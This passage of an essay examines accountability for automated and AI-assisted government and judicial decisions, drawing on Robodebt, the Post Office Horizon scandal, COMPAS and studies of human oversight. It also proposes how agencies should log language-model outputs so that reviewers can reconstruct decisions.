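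Australia has gone further with its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists automated decision-making among the bill's main changes. The bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Taken literally, this attributes to a computer the state of mind that the *Pintarich* majority could not find in the officer. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that the bill also contained hidden limits on review. Parliament had passed new NDIS laws by late August, according to the scheme's website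 (NDIS, 2026). A private member's bill introduced in September would instead generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary on the legislation-tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

The German line is sensible, but it protects people less than it appears to. The warehouse worker's claim involved no discretion, so a rule against automating discretion would have allowed the software to wrongly refuse it, along with every other claim affected by the same fault. The rule's advantage is that it limits full automation to decisions with a correct answer, which a tribunal can check.

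Under Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. This gives a claimant someone to hold to account, but it may also make an official solely responsible for a result she had no means of checking.

A claimant also needs to know that a computer was involved. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner examined what 23 federal agencies with statutory power to automate decisions had published about automation. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and ten did not mention automation.

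### Judges who use AI

Judges have less excuse than officials for handing over a decision to AI, because reviewing other people's decisions is their job. Some have experimented with it openly. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a Colombian judge who used AI to help make a ruling in 2023 and Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who began consulting it in 2024 about the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. The essay points out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such help, and a litigant cannot dispute an argument she doesn't know about.

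Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 reserves for judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Guidance elsewhere is less strict. In July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts issued interim guidance that permits AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions to it and tells users to verify the output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name but does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work.

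That same July, two American federal judges withdrew rulings. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after lawyers pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law on diversity programmes at issue. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that became public in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

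These mistakes came to light because lawyers on both sides read rulings closely. Lawyers can check a quotation in minutes, but they have no similar way to tell whether an AI summary made a judge overlook a witness. The Italian rule covers that case and the American guidance discourages it, but neither gives the losing party a way to find out whether it happened.

### Whether anyone can be responsible

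So far the law has always found someone to hold responsible, even if only the lawyer who signed. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines this would be unfair. In outline, his argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could know enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning system develops its own rules from experience, so the people who build and operate it may be unable to predict or control what it does.
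3. The system itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore some harms will have nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer work.

One reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but he knows that it may bite and could have chosen a different dog. Likewise, an agency head who launches a fraud score knows that it will wrongly flag some honest people, though not which ones. Matthias's defenders can answer that this makes the agency head responsible for taking a risk and not for each result. They are right about blame, because a careful launch and a reckless one may produce the same wrong refusal. But people who are wrongly flagged mainly need someone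 to correct the decision, repay them and explain it, and an agency can owe them all of that without being at fault.

Danaher argues that the gap can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody, and a machine could spare people the burden of making them. That might apply to rationing intensive care, but it has little bearing on a housing claim with a correct answer.

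The gap also seems to be rarer in public administration than one would expect from the argument. The arrears error, the unread tax letter and the invented circular were all foreseeable, and a person could have caught each of them by reading one document. Nobody at the city could have predicted that a learning system would invent that particular circular, but language models are known to invent sources, so the city had good reason to look it up. Matthias's problem may arise with a complex fraud score, but an agency that says it could not have predicted an error should first have to show that it checked the output.

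### Blame and the nearest official

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In a 2019 article she called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and she argued that the human operator of an automated system may likewise absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. Many people blamed the pilots, but years of reliable automation had left them little practice in flying by hand in those conditions.

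Australia's aged-care assessors are in a similar position. Since November 2025 they have had to enter their findings about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then sets the level of funding. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened received a lower classification, which the assessors could not override. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The assessor is the only person the family has met, so she is likely to be blamed for a classification she could not change. The Senate has passed a bill to let humans override such tools, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of the iTnews report.

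Elish's warning can be misused as an excuse. The official who refused the warehouse worker could have opened the payroll data. If he had twenty minutes and didn't look, he deserves some of the blame. If the agency gave him three minutes for each case, most of the blame belongs to whoever set that limit. To assign blame, an investigator needs to know what the official could see, how long he had and whether he could refuse to sign.

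Much of the confusion here comes from using "responsible" for three different things. Legal liability means having to put the harm right, and it often requires no fault. Political answerability means having to explain the decision to voters or their representatives, and possibly losing office over it. Moral blame depends on what a particular person knew and could have done. In the worker's case, the agency owes her the backdated money even if all its staff were careful. The minister has to explain the arrears error to parliament, even though she never saw the specification. Blame may belong to a programmer who ignored a warning, or to nobody. If an inquiry looks only for someone to blame, the worker may go unpaid, and if the agency pays her, the matter may be closed before anyone has explained the error.

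### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tested all three. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied totals for longer periods, usually a year. When people did not explain the difference or could not find old payslips, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as actual income.

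Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on a benefit. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns nothing while unemployed, so she correctly receives the full $500. But the system averages her annual income of $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only $300. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights and issues a debt of $2,600, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work seldom have them.

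When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. He counted people whose debts relied at least partly on averaging, so his total is lower than Ng's, which is over 600,000. The royal commission that reported in July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

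Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In December 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the statute. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later said no new legislation was needed. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejects this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

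Later warnings had little effect. In 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the courts, and it continued to use the method on everyone else. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, warned her superiors that year that the scheme was treating people unjustly. An outside law firm advised in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion.

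The government refunded the money and paid $112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. Holding individuals to account took longer. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total, but most had already left and faced no penalty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. The royal commission had also called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. According to iTnews, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one three years after the commission's report.

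Robodebt is poor evidence for a responsibility gap. The formula was simple division, and its flaw was obvious to a lawyer in 2014. The people who knew were spread across two departments, and the officials with the power to stop the scheme could act as though nobody had told them.

### Dividing the duties

An agency can make this harder by writing down each person's duties before it launches a system. Duties should go to people who have the power to perform them. For instance, an assessor who cannot override a tool is not deciding anything, and the agency head should answer for the result as an automated decision. The table includes a *system owner*, the manager in charge of a system's specification and daily running.

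| Role | Main duty | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Get legal authority for the method as well as the machine, and defend both in parliament | Lawyers have advised that a new law is necessary, and the proposal to cabinet omits this |
| Agency head | Answer for every decision in the agency's name, and stop a system that breaks the law | The agency keeps losing or settling individual cases and goes on using the same method |
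| System owner | Keep the rules, thresholds and prompts in line with the statute | Nobody can name the person who approved a threshold |
| Deciding official | Decide on the evidence, within delegated power, and report faults | She cannot explain a refusal except by repeating the system's output |
| Supplier | Tell the agency about changes and known faults, and give reviewers the information they need | A tribunal asks how the system reached a result and the agency replies that the method is a trade secret |

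The supplier will usually have this duty only if the contract creates it, so the agency has to negotiate the duty before buying the system. In the warehouse worker's case, the supplier may have built exactly what the agency ordered. The official should have opened the payroll data, and the system owner should have compared the specification with the statute. If the agency disciplines the official but doesn't correct the specification, the next claimant with back pay will get the same letter.

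## Keeping a record that a reviewer can use

An investigator can find out who neglected a duty only if someone kept the relevant material. Agencies sometimes withhold it, as when the government's first record in the humanities grants case left out how the grants had been chosen. Cobbe and colleagues describe a more ordinary cause of missing records, "unwitting opacity", in which the people who design and run a system don't write things down because they don't realize a reviewer will need the information.

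To prevent this, they propose that an agency plan the record around its future readers. At each step, the agency works out who may have to account for what, and to which reviewing body. It then keeps information that is accurate, relevant to that body, understandable to its readers, and no more detailed than the purpose requires.

### From commissioning to investigation

The framework divides the life of a system into four stages. The table applies them to the invented housing agency.

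| Stage | What the agency keeps | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose and legal basis, impact assessments, the specification, the contract | A court asks whether the agency told the supplier to exclude back pay |
| Model building | The origin of the training data, how staff labelled it, options they rejected, test results | An auditor asks whether anyone tested the system on claimants with back pay |
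| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions, what the official saw and did, the letter | A tribunal asks which payments the agency counted in one claim |
| Investigation | Audits and their findings, repairs, what the agency disclosed and to whom | A committee asks when the agency learned of the arrears error and what it did next |

Cobbe and colleagues added the first and last stages because earlier accounts of machine learning mostly began with the data and stopped once the system was running. An auditor who had only the model-building records would not see the specification that caused the arrears error.

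At the decision-making stage, they insist on a record of what happened, since practice often departs from the written procedure. The housing agency's manual may require officials to check the payroll data, but if an official skips that check, only a log of the files he opened will show it.

The framework follows the approach of English judges, who usually ask whether an official considered the relevant matters and ignored the irrelevant ones. A judge can often answer that from the designers' list of factors and the input data, without understanding the model's internal workings. If the agency's fraud score uses the time of day people apply, a claimant can argue from the list alone that this is irrelevant. The method is weaker when a model infers an irrelevant fact from permitted ones, such as a claimant's ethnicity from her postcode. The list of inputs won't show that inference, so somebody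 has to test the outputs.

### What a language model adds

When software applies fixed rules, an agency can keep the code and the inputs and repeat the calculation years later. A language model's output depends on more things, and several of them may have changed or disappeared by the time of an appeal.

The log therefore needs the exact prompt, including standing instructions that the official never sees and the claimant's details as the software inserted them. It needs the exact model version, because suppliers may update a model without changing its name. It also needs settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. If the software retrieved documents for the model to read, such as a page of guidance, the log should preserve their wording on that day. It should contain the full output, because the official's screen may show only a label. It should also include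 every change the official made before the letter went out.

Rerunning the same prompt is a poor substitute for this log because it can produce a different answer. A language model generates text in small pieces, and the software usually picks each piece at random according to probabilities the model assigns. Suppose that when the model classifies a $900 payment to the warehouse worker, it gives "wages" a probability of 80 per cent and "arrears" 20 per cent, and that in March it produced "wages". If the tribunal reruns the prompt in June, it has a one in five chance of getting "arrears" and wrongly concluding that the system had handled her claim correctly.

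Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable piece, but even this may not guarantee the same text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and a server that handles many requests together may change the order each time. When two pieces are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the software picks, and the text after it can then change too. The supplier may also have withdrawn the March version.

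A rerun can still help an auditor test the system's reliability. If the auditor repeats the worker's prompt 100 times and gets "arrears" about 20 times, the results show that the system is unreliable about back pay, which a single log entry would not show.

Neither method shows why the model gave its answer. Caputo warns that language models can give plausible explanations that do not reflect what led to the output. He suggests checking each piece of cited evidence against the file and testing the explanation on similar cases. If the explanation for a refusal is that the worker earned too much, a tester can lower the wages in the claim and run it again. If the model still recommends refusal, the explanation was probably wrong.

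### A dossier for each system

A decision log covers one claim. Caputo proposes a companion document for the whole system, the "Model and System Dossier", which an American agency would compile whenever it adopted an AI system to help make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover:

- what the system does, and how far officials use their discretion in practice
- where its data came from, and any known gaps
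- how well it performs, broken down by type of case and group of people
- how testers tried to make it fail, and why the agency went ahead despite any fault it could not fix
- how staff will notice if performance deteriorates
- what the agency can reconstruct about an individual output
- every change to the system, with reasons
- which officials own it and may alter it
- what the supplier's contract lets the agency inspect and disclose.

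Much of this already exists in guidance and in developers' voluntary documentation. Caputo's innovation is to make it part of the administrative record, so that a court can read it and a claimant can argue, for example, that the testing was inadequate. He would require much more for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts the post. Updates that in effect change a rule would trigger further duties.

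The warehouse worker's lawyer could learn from the dossier that nobody had tested the system on back pay, but not which payments the agency counted. The dossier's main weakness is that the agency writes it, so it may describe how the system was designed to be used rather than how officials use it. A reviewer therefore needs some decision logs to compare it with.

### One refusal on file

A usable log of the decision to refuse the worker could fit on a page. In this version of the example, the income limit is $6,000 over three months. She earned $5,700 in wages, so she qualified by $300, but the system also counted $900 in back pay, which put her $600 over.

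| Item | Entry | What a reviewer could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Three-month income below $6,000, one-off payments excluded | Whether the agency applied the right test |
| Authority | The claims official's name and the reference number of the delegation | Whether the person who signed had power to decide |
| Input | Payslips for December to February, including $900 marked "arrears" | Whether the disputed payment was back pay |
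| Instruction | "Add up all payments from the employer" | Whether the method was at fault, or only the reading of one payslip |
| System | Model version, settings, and the guidance retrieved on 10 March | Which other claims the same configuration handled |
| Output | "Income $6,600. Over limit. Recommend refusal." | What the system recommended, and on what figure |
| Official's part | Opened summary 10:02, approved 10:03, payslips not opened, no changes | Whether anyone considered the evidence |
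| Letter | Full text, sent 12 March | Whether the stated reasons match the file, and when time to appeal began |

When one item is missing from the record, some challenges can usually still succeed. If the agency loses the payslips, a worker who kept her own copies can still win by bringing them to the tribunal, but one who threw hers away can win only if her former employer helps.

Without the instruction, the tribunal can correct the worker's income and award her the money, but it can't tell whether the error came from a faulty method or a single slip. A claimant who wants a court to rule the method unlawful can't show what the method was, so the agency can repay one person and keep counting back pay in other cases.

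A missing system entry harms the people who never appealed. An auditor who knows that something went wrong with back pay, but not which version caused it, may have to recheck all 9,940 refusals from that year, about 3,300 hours of work. If the log narrows the search to 900 refusals, the recheck takes 300 hours.

If the record does not show what the official did, the agency can claim that he weighed the evidence, and the worker cannot prove otherwise. She then cannot show that the decision to refuse her was in substance automated, and she loses any safeguards that depend on showing it.

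### Methods that suppliers keep secret

Sometimes a record exists but the supplier refuses to let anyone see it. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and could not find out, because the system was another organisation's intellectual property. Courts have dealt with such secrets in very different ways.

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. The judge received a report in which COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the tool's developer, treated the weighting of the tool's factors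 as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate his risk score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine a sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that the method was secret and that nobody had completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin's population.

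Access to the inputs would have let Loomis find a wrong conviction date, but not a badly chosen weight. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful, but not how far off the score might be. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

Houston's teachers had more success challenging a secret score. Their school district used EVAAS, a score from the software company SAS that was meant to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher would get. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge found that teachers had no meaningful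 way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He reasoned that if a public body bases dismissals on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to strike down the policy, and that SAS could keep its code secret. The two sides settled, and the district agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers.

Teachers facing dismissal got more protection than a defendant facing prison. The best explanation is that the Houston score could largely decide the outcome, whereas the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several. But this distinction depends on judges knowing how much a score influenced them, and a log of inputs and outputs can't verify that.

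Spain's case concerned BOSCO, the government's own software for checking whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency group, asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, and two lower courts upheld the refusal, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code, because people have a strong interest in knowing how the state automates decisions about their social rights. The ruling is less helpful against a private supplier such as Northpointe, whose business depends on secrecy.

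Source code is most revealing for systems like BOSCO, which apply fixed rules that a programmer can compare with the statute. Even then, reviewers may not need the code. According to Civio, technical documents the government had already released showed that BOSCO was rejecting some people who qualified.

A claimant who has to choose should usually ask first for her own inputs and outputs, then for a chance to test the system with invented claims, and only then for the source code. If the system learns from data, the code mostly describes how it was trained, and the rules it learned are in numerical weights that are very hard to read. In Houston, the code and one teacher's file would not have been enough to recalculate that teacher's score, because it also depended on other teachers' data. Source code also doesn't show which version ran on 10 March, what the payslips contained or whether the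 official opened them.

Caputo suggests disclosing secret material in American litigation under a protective order, which lets the court and the challenger's experts examine it without making it public. He adds that a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it should not decide people's rights. Protective orders do little for a claimant who has neither a lawyer nor an expert.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

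Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran British post offices, had to disprove a computer's figures. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, which calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the subpostmaster's contract could require them to repay the shortfall. The Post Office often treated the shortfall as theft or false accounting, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself.

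Suppose Horizon records a £2,000 deposit twice. The branch appears to be £2,000 short, though nobody has taken anything. The subpostmaster can see the total, but to prove that the deposit was recorded twice, she may need detailed transaction data and error reports that Fujitsu holds.

English law once required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69, as the Post Office had wanted, according to Law Gazette. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on evidence from Horizon.

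A defendant can rebut the presumption, but as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains, the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Civil courts made the same assumption. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court accepted the Post Office's figures. The judgment, together with the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, bankrupted him. A judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, but only after more than 500 people sued jointly, with experts who could examine Fujitsu's error records. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

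Besides the presumption, another cause was the Post Office's failure to disclose faults that would have helped defendants. Section 69 might not have saved them, because courts had applied it leniently. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. A prosecutor could have met that standard with an assurance from a Fujitsu engineer, and some engineers did give such assurances. A new burden of proof will therefore achieve little unless the other side can also see the error reports.

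Reform has been slow. In 2020 the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies published *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, which the Ministry of Justice had requested. The ministry asked for views again in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, the ministry was worried that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working.

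An amendment debated in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 tried to address that worry. As Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records, it would have abolished the presumption but still allowed computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, the court would have had to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to use court rules instead. He also cited her account of stricter practice in France, Germany and India, where criminal justice had not "ground to a halt". Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

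The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not make the change. Most of these rules took effect on 5 October, and they cover matters from arrest warrants to internet domain names but not the reliability of computer evidence. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

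Academics from the Probable Futures project argue that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because many systems in criminal justice now produce probabilities. Such a system can work exactly as designed and still be wrong about a particular person. If one in ten people with a fraud score above 70 is honest, the system has not malfunctioned when it flags one of those honest people. A court therefore needs to know the error rate for similar cases, which a certificate that the machine was working would not include.

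The draft US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine output that works like expert testimony to the same standard of reliability as a human expert's opinion. *Ai Forensic Tools* (National Law Review, June 2026) still described the rule as a proposal and noted that it does not define "machine-generated". The rule would apply in federal courts. A tribunal hearing benefit claims may have looser rules of evidence, but it could reach a similar result by refusing to rely on a recommendation when the agency cannot produce the log behind it.

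### What recording costs

Storage is a small part of the expense for most agencies. If the log of each recommended refusal takes up two megabytes, the housing agency's 10,000 logs need 20 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Audio, video and detailed traces of everything a computer does need far more, which is one reason Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything. The other is that reviewers may be unable to find what matters in a huge record, so disclosing more can make an agency less transparent.

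Criminal investigations already have this problem. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the average fraud case involves over four million documents. British ministers plan to let police use AI to sort and summarise such material before they decide what to give the defence. This saves time but creates a new decision to record. As Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out, a search for words such as "fraud" may miss an innocuous email that would help the accused, and the choice of model and prompt affects the results. The police would need to log those searches for the same reasons the housing agency logs its refusals.

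Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. The worker's log holds her payslips and perhaps her address and family circumstances. Together, a benefits agency's logs describe many people who are poor or ill. Hackers would want them, and so might the police or immigration officers. The agency can limit access, record who opens each file and refer to a securely stored payslip instead of copying it into every log.

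Deleting logs early would protect privacy best, but it would also help an agency escape review. The worker has thirty days to appeal, but the courts took about four years to establish that Robodebt was unlawful. A sensible compromise is to keep the full log until the appeal and any later court case are over, then remove names and keep the instruction, version, figures and outcome for auditors. This reduces the privacy risk, though some claimants will still be identifiable from their figures.

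The log is also computer evidence and can be wrong. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a software fault in the courts service of England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost. An agency can make later changes detectable by depositing a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from the file, with an outside body such as the auditor. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. The fingerprint doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so someone still has to compare a few logs with the original payslips.

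Caputo's dossier will work only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, for instance because one evaluation can serve thousands of decisions. If the two grow together, he accepts that the dossier will only add paperwork and his proposal will have failed. Decision logs are a safer investment for an agency with little money, because software can write most of each entry. But the agency has to start logging before the first decision, because nobody can reconstruct months later which files an official opened.

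## Making the official's judgement real

A log can show that an official spent one minute on the warehouse worker's refusal, but it can't make him think about the case. Legislators have often assumed that officials will. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that require or recommend human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that an official must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

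Green argues that those who wrote these policies rarely checked whether people can do this, and that most research suggests they can't. People tend to defer to automated systems and look less carefully themselves, which psychologists call *automation bias*. London police testing live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm to its users, a popular remedy, can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.

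He also claims that ineffective oversight does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a tool that nobody would trust on its own, while the official who signs takes the blame. Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm that sorts job seekers as objective and precise, then called it a "second opinion" that staff would review when people objected. Green finds Wisconsin's *Loomis* ruling circular, because the court trusted judges' discretion to make the risk score acceptable, then upheld the sentence on the ground that the score had not changed it. There is no reason to show a judge a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score may change one, the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

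This second claim depends heavily on the first. If officials reliably caught mistakes, the public would have good reason to feel reassured, except about tools that would be unjust even if they worked perfectly. But much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other predictions, and he wrote before agencies began giving officials language models that can cite a line in a file.

### Reviewers and judges with language models

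In American debt cases, a court can issue a default judgment, which orders a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit to pay without a hearing. In Los Angeles, only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that the court should have refused 4 per cent outright, reduced the sum in 10 per cent and demanded corrections in 32 per cent.

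The researchers then built an assistant that uses a language model to recommend whether each requirement is met and highlights the supporting passage in the court papers. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without it, and gave each student 12 cases. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and students took 26 per cent less time. The biggest improvements came where students had to search many pages for one fact, and they made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47 per cent fewer about the date of the last payment.

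Students with the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although the difference may be due to chance. This is evidence against the broadest version of Green's claim. It also fits his explanation that oversight fails because judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. In Los Angeles, checking was easier than starting from nothing, because students could read a highlighted date faster than they could find it themselves. A housing official can likewise check whether the word "arrears" appears on a payslip, but has no similar way to check a fraud score of 71.

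The study provides less evidence about the most serious mistakes, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment altogether. The students caught eight of these without the assistant and nine with it. They also had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, which probably made those without the assistant better at reviewing than hurried court staff.

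*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Pakistan's trial courts, in which 1,559 judges were randomly divided into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent.

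Appeals fell slightly, which Mehmood and colleagues treat as a sign that quality did not suffer, but this is weak evidence that the rulings were right, because people appeal only if they suspect a mistake and can afford to appeal. Judges also used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The trial therefore shows that a language model can help judges work faster, but not how well they resist a wrong recommendation about who should win.

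Judges who are given the older risk scores may decide much as they did before. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Three ways to misjudge advice

An official can accept wrong advice, reject correct advice, or use discretion unequally. All three can look like ordinary decisions in the case file, and fixing one can make another worse.

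| Failure | Example at the housing agency | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | He approves a refusal that counts back pay as wages | Approved recommendations |
| Rejecting right advice | He awards the supplement to someone whose wages really are over the limit | Overrides |
| Using discretion unequally | He opens the payslips only for claimants who remind him of his neighbours | Similar files from different groups of claimants |

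People accept wrong advice more easily when it is nearly right. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. They did far better when the model's wrong answer was out of scope than when it was nearly right. A housing official would probably notice a refusal based on an unrelated law, but might miss one that wrongly added back pay to wages, because the calculation looks ordinary.

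The rejection of correct advice is harder to study in bail cases because nobody sees what would have happened after the opposite decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by randomising whether the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes. The score feeds into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature.

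In a simplified example of their method, two randomly assigned groups each have 1,000 defendants, so about the same number in each would behave well if released on a signature. Suppose 580 people in the group with scores are released this way and behave well, compared with 560 in the group without. The judge must then have demanded needless bail from about 20 more people in the group without scores, though nobody can identify them.

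The analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the full trial, so its results are provisional. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70 to 75 per cent but did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. The judge's overrides were not reliably right, but always following the recommendation would have been worse, because it would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

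A separate problem is that officials can use their discretion unequally even when the tool treats people alike. Green cites American studies in which judges were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or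 an expert.

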